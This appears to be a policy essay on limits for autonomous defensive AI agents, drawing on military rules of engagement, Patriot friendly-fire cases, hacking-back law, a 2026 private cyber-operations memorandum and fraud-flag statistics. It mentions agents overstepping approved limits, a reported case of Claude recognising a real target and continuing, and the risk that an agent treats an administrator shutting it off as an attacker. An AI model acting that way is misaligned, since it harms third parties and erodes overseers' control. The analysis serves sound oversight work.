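The 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12, the American military's doctrine on cyberspace operations, divides defence into internal defensive measures and response actions, according to where it happens. Internal defensive measures take place within the defended network and include hunting for intruders and removing them. Response actions take place outside that network, without permission from the owner of the affected system. Dotterrer and colleagues follow the usage of the 2022 edition.

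A response action needs a properly coordinated military order and attention to its scope, objectives and rules of engagement. It usually happens in foreign cyberspace, so it can offend another government, and some response actions could damage equipment badly enough to count as a use of force. Another agency of the defender's own government may also be monitoring the targeted server and want it left undisturbed. A technician busy with an intrusion is poorly placed to weigh these considerations.

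The distinction between internal measures and response actions depends on whose systems are affected and has little to do with how much damage an action causes. Wiping twenty of one's own computers is an internal measure, while reading one log file on somebody else's server is a response action.

The doctrine also classifies systems. Protected American and partner systems are "blue", those that an adversary owns or controls are "red", and all others are "grey". An adversary's presence on a machine does not by itself amount to control, so the supplier's server may well still be grey even if an attacker has got into it.

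The Standing Rules have a section on defending computer networks, but little of it is readable in the released copy. Two of the readable lines mention actions to identify the source of a hostile act and actions that affect "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally". American planners had evidently considered interfering with intermediary systems by 2005, but the readable text does not show under what conditions.

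The section on satellites is probably the closest thing in the Standing Rules to guidance for the hospital, because satellites share orbits much as companies share servers. Any commander who controls a satellite may protect it passively, for instance by moving it or switching it off. Using force to defend it calls for much more care. The commander has to consider whether anyone can predict a weapon's effects on other satellites, should prefer effects that are local, reversible and temporary, and should avoid harmful interference with satellites belonging to non-hostile parties.

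### The Patriot cases of 2003

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. Crews can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, apparently mistaking it for an enemy radar, but nobody was hurt.

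The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot battery was there to protect ground troops from missiles. As the Tornado descended, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery itself. The classification relied on the aircraft's flight profile and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

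The crew could have held fire, and the board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. They also saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board criticised the rules of engagement as too weak to stop a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile and shot down.

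The crew had authority to destroy missiles aimed at them and applied it to the wrong object, though nobody involved meant to go beyond their job. Barnes's simulated defenders misapplied isolation in much the same way.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the second loss in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, and the missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

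The standby order had put a person back in control, but only until that person did something without understanding its consequences. In its 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and identified friendly aircraft poorly. The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible. It also credited the Patriot with real success against Iraqi ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for people to deliberate, so removing the automation altogether would also have cost lives.

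### What the Pentagon requires of supervised weapons

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An operator still supervises some of these weapons.

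Under the Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before forces receive it. Supervised defensive weapons are exempt from that review if they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, and defend a base or crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle. The 2012 version allowed this kind of local defence only for crewed sites and vehicles, but the 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

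A weapon that does not need senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. The most useful one for a defensive agent is that the weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. Developers must also test it against opponents who adapt. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, and should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Such controls could have helped the officer who ordered the launchers ready on 2 April.

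A substantially modified weapon needs a new review if the changes take it outside what officials approved. New software, a new set of targets or a new place of use can trigger this. By that standard, a hospital that gave its agent a newer language model would have to approve the agent again.

The directive may already have changed, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* puts the deadline at 90 days, in early September. Senator Gallego (2026) worried in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid revision could shorten testing or curtail human judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions but keeping their basic structure. Congress is also considering draft legislation, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate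 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes its path as uncertain.

The 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and this exclusion matters more here than any of its requirements. The Pentagon's best-known rules for machines that defend things therefore leave out software that defends networks, and anyone who applies them to the hospital's agent is doing so by analogy.

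### The hospital's agent under these rules

Copying patient records is not a use of force in the military sense, so the definitions need adapting. A hostile act could be defined as the unauthorised removal of records, and hostile intent as the threat of it. Under these definitions, the transfer to the supplier might be a hostile act or a harmless backlog.

The Standing Rules suggest a step that the agent's menu of responses lacks. When American forces at sea see a foreign force threatening Americans or their property, they should, where appropriate, contact that force and find out why it is acting. The hospital's equivalent is to telephone the supplier. A call can take place while the traffic is blocked, it harms nobody, and it might reveal the backlog within minutes. (The agent should use a number from the hospital's own records, since an attacker who controls the supplier's server may also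 be reading its email.)

If the agent has good reason to suspect theft, necessity allows it to act for as long as the theft goes on. Blocking the traffic stops the transfer, and isolating the ward computer keeps it from sending the records somewhere else. Once the agent has done both, it has little left to defend against. Cancelling all the supplier's accounts would go further than necessary unless somebody is misusing them, and shutting down the supplier's server would go much further.

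Necessity also limits what the agent may do when it blocks the transfer only after half the records have gone. If the theft has stopped, entering the supplier's server to get the records back is no longer self-defence.

Logging in just to look around fails because it is a response action, since the supplier owns the server and gave the password only for deliveries. Proportionality is not much of an obstacle, because logging in would probably break nothing. The hospital's agent would be entering to search, and the law of the sea makes a similar distinction between search and rescue. A ship may enter another country's waters without permission to rescue people in danger if it knows reasonably well where they are, but it may not enter to search for them. The Standing Rules repeat this distinction.

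So the military tests permit the same actions as the hospital's policy, blocking and isolating. But under the necessity test, the agent should restore the connection as soon as the supplier has convincingly explained the backlog, even if the policy's hour is not yet up.

Directive 3000.09 fits the hospital case less well. The one-hour limit and the ban on touching clinical equipment resemble the limits on time and area that apply to supervised weapons. But the directive's exemption for local defence depends on distinguishing attacks on equipment from attacks on people. That distinction is hard to draw in a hospital, because isolating a computer can delay a patient's treatment.

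### Where the comparison breaks down

Judging intent is harder in a network than in the air. A pilot can fly alongside an unidentified aircraft and look at it, as the Standing Rules call for when feasible, but a network defender sees traffic from a machine whose owner may not know what it is sending. AI agents make intent even harder to judge. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each. They argue that identity and accountability become much harder to trace under such conditions. Automated defenders may also struggle to recognise hostile intent, which mostly requires reasoning about context. Dotterrer and colleagues report that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at rapid choices, such as which machine to contain, but struggle with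 tasks that require this kind of reasoning.

Attacks also pass through machines owned by third parties, whom the self-defence test does little to protect. The Standing Rules warn against confusing proportionality in self-defence with minimising collateral damage. The test compares the force used with the force required to stop the attacker, so it does not count losses to bystanders. American forces must still consider bystanders, because the law of armed conflict separately forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians.

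An agent whose designer copied only the self-defence test would lack that second protection. If the attacker were publishing patient records straight from the supplier's server, blocking the hospital's own traffic would no longer help, and only shutting down the server would stop the continuing hostile act. The test would then seem to permit the shutdown, however many other hospitals were waiting for results from that server.

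Other parts of the doctrine would be dangerous to copy. Under the Standing Rules, limits on what a commander may do to accomplish a mission never limit the commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. This exemption is reasonable for people who might otherwise die, but a defensive agent's mission is defence, so the same exemption would leave it with no limits. *Rules of Engagement* notes that even for soldiers, the line between mission and self-defence is not always clear.

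The definition of a hostile act could cause a similar problem because it includes force that directly impedes the mission or duties of American forces. A careless adaptation for a software agent could classify an administrator who switches the agent off for maintenance as an attacker.

The biggest difference is in who can authorise the action. A military technical team that wants to act on a foreign server can ask its superiors, and the chain of command ends with a government that has a state's right of self-defence. A hospital's chain of approval ends with a chief executive, who has no more right to enter the supplier's server than the agent does. Higher approval inside the hospital can make the decision more careful, but permission to enter the server has to come from the supplier or from the law.

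### The case for using the doctrine anyway

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, law professor Margulies (2020) argues that proportionality can still govern the autonomous cyber agents that states use to defend themselves against other states. Margulies acknowledges that such agents can be brittle, biased and hard to explain, and that people tend to trust them too much. But an intrusion can do serious damage in seconds, and a very strict reading of proportionality would reward whoever attacks first. Margulies would therefore allow an attacked state some leeway in how it responds, provided that it has taken every feasible precaution to limit the harm.

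The doctrine depends less on perfect judgement during an attack because the state takes many of the precautions earlier, when it trains the agent, or later, when it repairs what the agent broke. Margulies concedes that a full legal duty to take precautions in this kind of self-defence is still emerging. For now, precautions serve mainly as evidence that a state took proper care.

Margulies groups the precautions into reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. Reconnaissance means learning about an adversary's network before any attack. It is the hardest of the four to apply to a hospital, which should not map any network but its own. But Margulies counts decoy files as reconnaissance, and the hospital can plant fake records in its own systems. Coordination means that the agent should not depend on a single algorithm or sensor, and that another system should often monitor it. The Tornado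 might have survived if the Patriot crew could have compared their display with a wider picture of the airspace.

Repair is the precaution least familiar in ordinary security work. Margulies would require a state to help fix the damage from its countermeasures where it feasibly can, including damage to third countries. Similarly, a hospital that wrongly cut off its supplier could owe the supplier prompt reconnection and help clearing the delayed results. Review means regularly checking how agents have performed in the field. It matters even more when the mistake was in the software before anyone switched it on, as with the Patriot's classification criteria.

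## Acting on other people's computers: cases and law

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading between Windows computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and Blaster did this through a flaw in a service that lets one computer run procedures on another. A week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), to counter it. Welchia broke in through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to download and install Microsoft's security patches. It then searched for more computers to infect.

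Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004, or after 120 days if that came sooner. But it searched for new machines by sending test messages to long lists of addresses, and on some networks there were enough of these messages to cause problems. When the US State Department found the worm in September, the department shut down its network for nine hours to remove it. According to Microsoft, the worm also sometimes failed to install the patch, so some owners had an infected computer that was still unprotected.

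Welchia would have protected many people if it had worked perfectly, but it would still have been an intrusion. An owner who hasn't installed a patch may be careless, or may be testing it first in case it breaks the program that runs a pharmacy. Welchia's author could not tell these owners apart and didn't ask them. The worm had a set task and an expiry date, but nobody with authority over those computers had authorised it. Welchia followed a fixed script. A language-model agent could adapt to each machine it reached, which might prevent some of the damage, but it would have no more permission than Welchia had.

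### The FBI's removal of web shells in 2021

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. They planted web shells, small scripts that let an outsider send commands to a server over the web. Many owners found and removed the shells, but by April hundreds of American servers still had them, and a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove them. FBI staff connected to the shells, copied them as evidence, and sent each server a command to delete only the shell.

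Like Welchia, the FBI acted without the owners' consent, and many owners learned of it only afterwards. But a judge had approved the plan first. The warrant covered one kind of file for about two weeks, and the FBI had to try to notify the owners. FBI staff could get in because the hackers had left a way in, much as the hospital's agent can get into the supplier's server with a stored password, but their authority to do so came from the court.

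The FBI did not patch the flaws or look for anything else the hackers had installed, so an owner who did nothing could be hacked again the next day. An autonomous agent told to secure those servers would have had a protective reason to do both. But a patch can break an email server, and searching for other malware means reading more of what is on a private machine. The narrow operation may have done less good than a broad one, but it was much easier to justify to a judge.

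When law enforcement removes malware or takes down a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), it has usually acted with a court's authorisation, the cooperation of foreign partners, or both (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*).

### What American law forbids a victim to do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), the main American law on computer intrusion, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It separately forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending code or commands. The law covers practically any machine connected to the internet, and "damage" includes making data or a system unavailable. It makes no exception for victims, so a company that finds its stolen data on somebody else's server may not access that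 server without authorisation. Stener points out in *Delegating Hacking Back* that victims have to rely instead on law enforcement agencies that are short of resources and overburdened.

Suppose the hospital and its supplier are both American. This law does not stop the agent from blocking traffic, isolating the ward computer or cancelling the supplier's accounts, because these are all actions on the hospital's own systems (though the supplier might have a complaint under its contract). Disabling the supplier's server is the clearest violation. The law treats damage more seriously if it could impair somebody's medical care, and here it could affect patients at several hospitals. Breaking in through a software flaw is also plainly access without authorisation.

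The stored password is a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he could lawfully use for work. The Supreme Court held that this did not exceed authorised access, because people exceed it when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and a bad purpose alone is not enough. The hospital's agent has therefore probably not broken this law if it logs in and looks only at the folder where the hospital delivers records, but it probably has if it finds a way into logs that the supplier keeps closed to customers. If the password also opens the logs but the contract mentions only deliveries, the answer is uncertain, because the court did not decide whether a limit has to be technical or can be set by a contract.

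The agent overreaches in all three logins, because the hospital's policy authorises none of them. If the hospital rewrote the policy to allow them, the agent would be within its remit, but the hospital could still be breaking the law.

Companies have lawful ways to act against criminals. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a Microsoft unit that dismantles criminal infrastructure by legal means and a newer threat disruption unit at Google. Firms also take down malicious websites and police their own services for fraudulent accounts. These large companies have lawyers and can see much of the internet, but a hospital can do little of this by itself.

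### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Representative Tom Graves of Georgia proposed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence against prosecution for entering the attacker's computer. It would have covered entry to establish who was responsible and share the evidence with the authorities, to disrupt an ongoing intrusion, or to study the attacker's methods.

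Before entering, the victim had to notify an FBI task force. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the steps planned to preserve evidence and to prevent damage to intermediary computers that the attacker did not own. The victim then had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge that it had received the notice, but the FBI did not have to approve the plan.

The bill withheld protection from victims who destroyed other people's data or intentionally broke into an intermediary's machine, and it left injured outsiders free to sue. Under those terms, if an attacker had hacked the supplier's server, the supplier would still own it and would probably count as an intermediary, so the hospital's agent could not enter. If the supplier itself were the thief, the agent could enter. The agent would therefore need to know who was behind the transfer before entering the server, even though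 its purpose in entering would be to find that out.

Congress declined to pass the bill both times. Stener says this was because of concerns about attribution (working out who is behind an attack), foreign policy and immunity.

### The argument over hacking back

The case for letting companies hack back is serious. CSIS cites some estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Ransomware gangs often work from countries that will not arrest them, so they can fail many times with few consequences. Large technology firms own much of the infrastructure the gangs use, and some effectively have the intelligence capabilities of a state. These firms could act sooner than the police and against many more targets.

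The case is most convincing for things that only criminals use. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot programme, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Seizing a wallet would not delay a hospital's laboratory results, although some of the money in it may belong to earlier victims.

One objection is that companies will get the wrong target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes a panel at which Jason Kikta, of the software company Automox, called the idea that private firms would be better at attribution than the National Security Agency "farcical". He may be underrating firms that see the attack on their own networks, but with agents even a low error rate would do a lot of harm. If attribution is right 95% of the time (an invented figure), a team that enters 20 servers a year will enter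 about one by mistake, while an agent that enters 2,000 will enter about 100 by mistake.

Even a company that has identified the right gang can harm someone else, because gangs hide behind computers they have hijacked or rented. The bill included protections for intermediaries, but the company under attack would have had to recognise an intermediary's computer from outside.

Retaliation is another risk. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that operations against foreign criminals could escalate the campaigns that hostile states coordinate with those criminals. Companies uninvolved in the original operation could be among those hit. CSIS reports that firms also worry about violence against their staff, particularly from drug cartels.

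Private operations can also interfere with government ones. At the same panel, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology worried that a company might disrupt a gang just as prosecutors were about to indict its members. Checking every operation with other agencies would prevent this but would use up the time the government hoped to save by bringing in companies.

Supporters of hacking back mostly point to the skill and scale of private companies, while opponents mostly object to letting those companies choose the targets. A government could in principle hire the companies and choose the targets itself, and the United States is now trying to do roughly that.

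### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which private American companies, under federal control, may conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. "Surveillance" operations mean secretly entering a computer to collect information, and "effects" operations include disrupting or destroying systems. The document is in effect a remit for companies, and it is more detailed than most remits that organisations write for their software agents.

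The programme relies on an exemption in the federal computer crime law, 18 U.S.C. 1030, for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company acting for such an agency. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the Institute for Security and Technology panel that the memorandum creates no new legal authority and cannot override the computer crime law.

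A company must pass vetting of its skill, record, premises and staff, and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. They review its participation in the programme at least once a year.

Two directors, one from each department, have to review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. This is stricter than pre-authorisation and goes well beyond the acknowledgement that the failed bill required from the FBI.

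The directors may not approve an operation that results in a "critical outcome". An action counts as one if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to rise to the level of a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Because the definition says "likely", the rule, read literally, might not stop an operation with a one-in-five chance of killing somebody. The definition also leaves out financial losses, so shutting down twenty innocent firms for a week might not count. The programme must also follow American law and the country's international obligations, which could rule out such operations. Cooper and Chertoff add that it's unclear whether critical outcomes are forbidden altogether or somebody more senior could approve them.

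If a company discovers that it has gone beyond the approved limits, it must stop, follow procedures to minimise the intrusion, and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme. It must also notify the centre immediately if it comes to believe that an approved operation may lead to a critical outcome. The examples of going beyond the limits all involve a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. The duty is wider than these examples, but whether it protects, say, a clinic in Portugal whose server a gang has hijacked will depend on how carefully the directors wrote the limits of that operation.

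The most questionable rule concerns states. The programme may not target a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction, but everyone must assume there is no such connection unless clear intelligence shows one. A gang that takes some money and some orders from a government could therefore still be a lawful target. The definition is narrower than CSIS suggests when it takes the memorandum to forbid operations against state-associated groups.

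The presumption saves time, since CSIS thinks that separating criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, long enough to miss the chance to act. But it also means that the less anyone knows about a group, the more easily a company may attack it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, notes that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to tell apart from the government. Cooper and Chertoff suspect that the rule may be partly meant to allow action against proxies, which would make the ambiguity deliberate. Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, asked in Cybersecurity Dive whether the programme is a slippery slope towards private operations against states.

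If a designer gave the hospital's agent a similar presumption, the agent would treat an outside server as the attacker's unless clear evidence showed otherwise. The agent cannot see such evidence from inside the hospital, so the supplier's server would be a target by default.

The programme would do little for the hospital that night. The supplier is an American company, and participants who hit a server like that by mistake must leave it alone. If the records had gone on to a gang's server abroad, the hospital could give what it knew to a participating company, which could then propose an operation, but the records would be long gone before anyone approved it.

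### The missing procedures and AI agents

The memorandum gave the two directors 60 days, until 11 October, to write operating procedures, and they may not approve any operation that doesn't comply with those procedures. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and moving to staff the programme's leadership. Payment and protections for participating firms were unresolved. The directors may have finished some or all of the procedures without publishing them, especially since parts must conform to a classified annex. A first report on the programme is due in February 2027, but it goes to two White House officials, and the memorandum does not call for its publication.

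Those procedures will matter a great deal for AI agents, which the memorandum never mentions. It directs the National Coordination Center to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate, which could mean little more than processing forms. Just Security points out that the text does not exclude operations by AI agents, and expects the administration to be open to such operations.

It isn't settled who would operate the agent. ComplexDiscovery notes that some passages describe the companies conducting operations, while another refers to operations by the departments' own staff. Companies might therefore break into targets themselves, or they might only propose targets and build tools for officials to use.

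Written approval is also hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own next step. Suppose the directors approve an operation against one server. The agent gets in, finds that the gang has moved its files to another server, and has a password for that one too. A person would probably stop and ask, but an agent might treat the move as part of the same operation. The memorandum has no rule on how large a change needs a new approval. The agent would lose most of its speed if the directors approved every step, but if they approved a broad objective, the agent would choose the targets, which the signature requirement was supposed to prevent.

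The duty to stop has a similar gap, because it begins when the company discovers that it has exceeded its limits. If the company's agent notes in its reasoning that a server looks American, but no employee has read the note, it isn't clear whether the company has discovered anything. This matters in practice because Claude, in Anthropic's exercises, sometimes recognised that a target was real and carried on.

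For AI operations, Just Security proposes adding approval of each system by senior officials, narrower targets, stronger penalties, and notice to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. It also calls for testing on realistic practice networks, live monitoring, and a way for operators to shut an agent down. These proposals would slow the programme, and its supporters would probably object mainly to that. But an operation that goes wrong because it was rushed could do far more harm than the delay.

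### Japan's law of 2025

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law that lets specially designated police officers enter and neutralise servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The law takes effect in stages through 2027. The armed forces may also take such action, on the prime minister's order, if an attack is especially serious and organised. An independent commission normally has to approve the action first, but in an emergency officials can act and report to the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, they have to consult the foreign minister. The law gives private companies no right to hack back, but operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks to the government.

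| | The American bill (never passed) | The American memorandum | Japan's law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who enters the computer | The victim | Vetted companies, or possibly officials using their help | Police or armed forces |
| Who must respond first | The FBI, but only to acknowledge the notice | Two federal directors, who must approve in writing | An independent commission, except in an emergency |
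| What makes a computer a target | It belongs to the attacker | It belongs to a foreign criminal group that no state runs | Attackers are using it and serious harm may follow |

The bottom row is the most important for innocent intermediaries. A Japanese officer does not have to decide whether a gang or a government is behind an attack before acting, because the legal test is what the server is doing. This avoids the guesswork in the American presumption, but it openly allows the state to enter a hijacked machine whose owner has done nothing wrong. Japan relies on the commission to limit such entries, and it's too early to know how strict the commission will be.

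If the hospital and its supplier were in Japan, the hospital's agent would be no freer to log in than in America. But it could quickly give the authorities good evidence, and they might be able to act against the server during the theft.

### Who is liable when an agent crosses the line

Courts cannot fine or imprison an agent, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. A hospital executive who orders an agent to disable a supplier's server has committed much the same offence as one who orders an employee to do it. Criminal blame is harder to assign if the executive said only "stop the theft" and the agent picked the server. The main offences in 18 U.S.C. 1030 require intent, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that any person intended the intrusion. Intent would be easier to prove if the hospital had seen its agent enter outside systems before and left it running.

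The supplier has better prospects in a civil case. It could sue for negligence without showing that anyone intended the break-in, and it would cite the agent's administrator account and the stored password as evidence of carelessness. The hospital would struggle to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that a chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements, although that was a small claim about misleading fare advice, not hacking. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, so a hospital that had properly restricted its agent's access would be in a much stronger position.

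An employee who hacks the supplier against orders can go to prison, and the hospital may be able to argue that the employee was acting outside the job. If an agent hacks the supplier, there is no such employee to hold responsible. The hospital might try to recover its losses from the company that sold the agent, but success would depend on the contract and on whether the product was defective or the hospital had set it up badly.

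Federal contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits under state law, but Cooper and Chertoff explain that a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor denies them this immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. If an agent run by a company in the federal programme bypasses its limits, it is by definition acting outside government supervision, so the company is likely to lose its immunity. No immunity doctrine protects against federal criminal charges, and it is unclear whether private companies could claim the immunity that federal officers have from state charges. Foreign courts need not recognise any American protection.

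Bailey told the panel that companies must follow the government's directions without discretion if they want protection, and that "they're buying a lot of risk without much protection". But a language-model agent is useful largely because it has discretion. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*, written for the law firm's corporate clients, warns that using such agents makes an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits, and that the company could then forfeit its bond or face civil claims "at machine speed". In a later commentary, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives at the largest companies will accept such poorly defined risks.

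CSIS recommends that Congress give participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider after a year. The protection would probably attract more companies. Unless Congress also compensated outsiders, though, a company whose agent shut down the wrong server could ignore the owner's losses, and would have less reason to control the agent.

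## Fraud prevention: freezing, accusing and reporting

The accounts a bank's fraud agent can freeze are records on the bank's own machines, so the agent seldom has a reason to break into anyone else's computer. The laws that keep the hospital's agent out of its supplier's server therefore do little to stop the bank's agent from locking a customer out of a savings account. A freeze counts as containment if it is judged by where it happens, but most of the harm falls on the customer, who may have no other money for the rent. A remit that only confined a fraud agent to the bank's own systems would give customers almost no protection.

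### The fraud ladder

Suppose the hospital's finance office receives a $60,000 invoice from the laboratory supplier with a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone who has broken into the supplier's email may have sent the invoice with their own account number. The finance office orders the payment through the hospital's bank, which has an agent whose mandate is to stop fraud.

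| Rung | What the bank's agent does | Who suffers if the invoice was genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Rates the payment's risk | Nobody yet |
| Ask for confirmation | Asks the finance office whether it means to pay this account | The finance office, which loses a few minutes |
| Delay | Holds the payment while the bank checks | The supplier, which waits for its money |
| Refuse | Declines to send the payment | The supplier, and patients if it stops testing samples |
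| Freeze | Stops all payments from the hospital's account | The hospital's staff and everyone else it owes |
| Close the account | Ends the bank's relationship with the hospital | The hospital, which must find a bank that will take it |
| Share a warning | Tells other banks that the new account is suspect | The supplier, which those banks may turn away |
| Report | Names the supplier or a clerk to the authorities | Whoever the report names |

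In what the British call authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Asking for confirmation is easy but doesn't help much, because a clerk who believes a fake invoice will say yes. A delay is more useful because it gives the bank time to telephone the supplier.

Warning other banks about a customer or reporting the customer to the authorities is harder to undo than freezing an account. A bank can reopen an account within a day, but it cannot make other banks delete a warning they have already copied into their own systems. American banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law forbids them to tell the customer, which makes a mistaken report hard for the customer to correct.

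Doing nothing can also be an error. If the invoice is fake and the agent lets the payment through, the hospital loses $60,000.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. These figures are invented, but fraud is rare among real payments too.

- Frauds flagged: 1,000 × 90% = 900
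- Honest payments flagged: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990
- All flags: 900 + 9,990 = 10,890
- Share of flags that are fraud: 900 ÷ 10,890 = about 8%

The detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. It classifies 99% of all payments correctly, but about 11 of every 12 payments it flags are honest because honest payments far outnumber frauds.

An 8% chance of fraud is enough to justify a short delay. Suppose the average fraud costs its victim $1,000, and a day's delay causes an honest customer $10 worth of trouble. Delaying every flagged payment would cost honest customers about $100,000 and could save victims up to $900,000, if the bank uses the day well.

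If the bank instead closes the account and reports the customer after every flag, and this costs each innocent customer $2,000, innocent customers lose about $20 million in total. The delay could already have stopped the theft, so the closures and reports would have to prevent a great deal of future fraud to be worth it. The bank also can't tell from a flag alone who committed the fraud, and in the invoice example the customer would be the victim.

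The odds that a flagged payment is fraudulent are 900 to 9,990, or about 1 to 11. To be 95% sure before accusing anyone, the bank needs odds of 19 to 1, so it needs further evidence that is about 211 times as likely to appear if the payment is fraudulent as if it is honest. The detector's flag was only 90 times as likely (90% against 1%). A second detector, equally good and wholly independent of the first, would leave 810 frauds and about 100 honest payments, so 89% of the payments flagged by both would be fraudulent, which is still short of 95%.

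Two models that read the same payment data are unlikely to be independent, because both will probably mistake the same unusual but honest payment for fraud. Phoning the supplier provides a different kind of evidence and could settle whether the payment is honest.

Flags also accumulate. If flags fall at random, a customer who makes 20 honest payments a month has a 91% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, they probably fall unevenly. Someone who sends money to relatives in several countries may be flagged constantly while a neighbour is never flagged, and an agent that treats earlier flags as evidence will rate the same innocent person as more suspicious each month.

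The bank can set a higher threshold, so that the detector flags fewer honest payments but misses more frauds. It can also respond more severely to payments with the highest scores. Either way, a more severe response requires stronger evidence.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud, and it accused people the system flagged with very little review. The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed fixed decision rules, so it had much less discretion than a modern agent would, but it could take a case from first suspicion to collecting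 the money without anyone's help.

When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. Although MiDAS had no means of judging intent, it found that claimants who didn't answer had deliberately deceived the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

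The system then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

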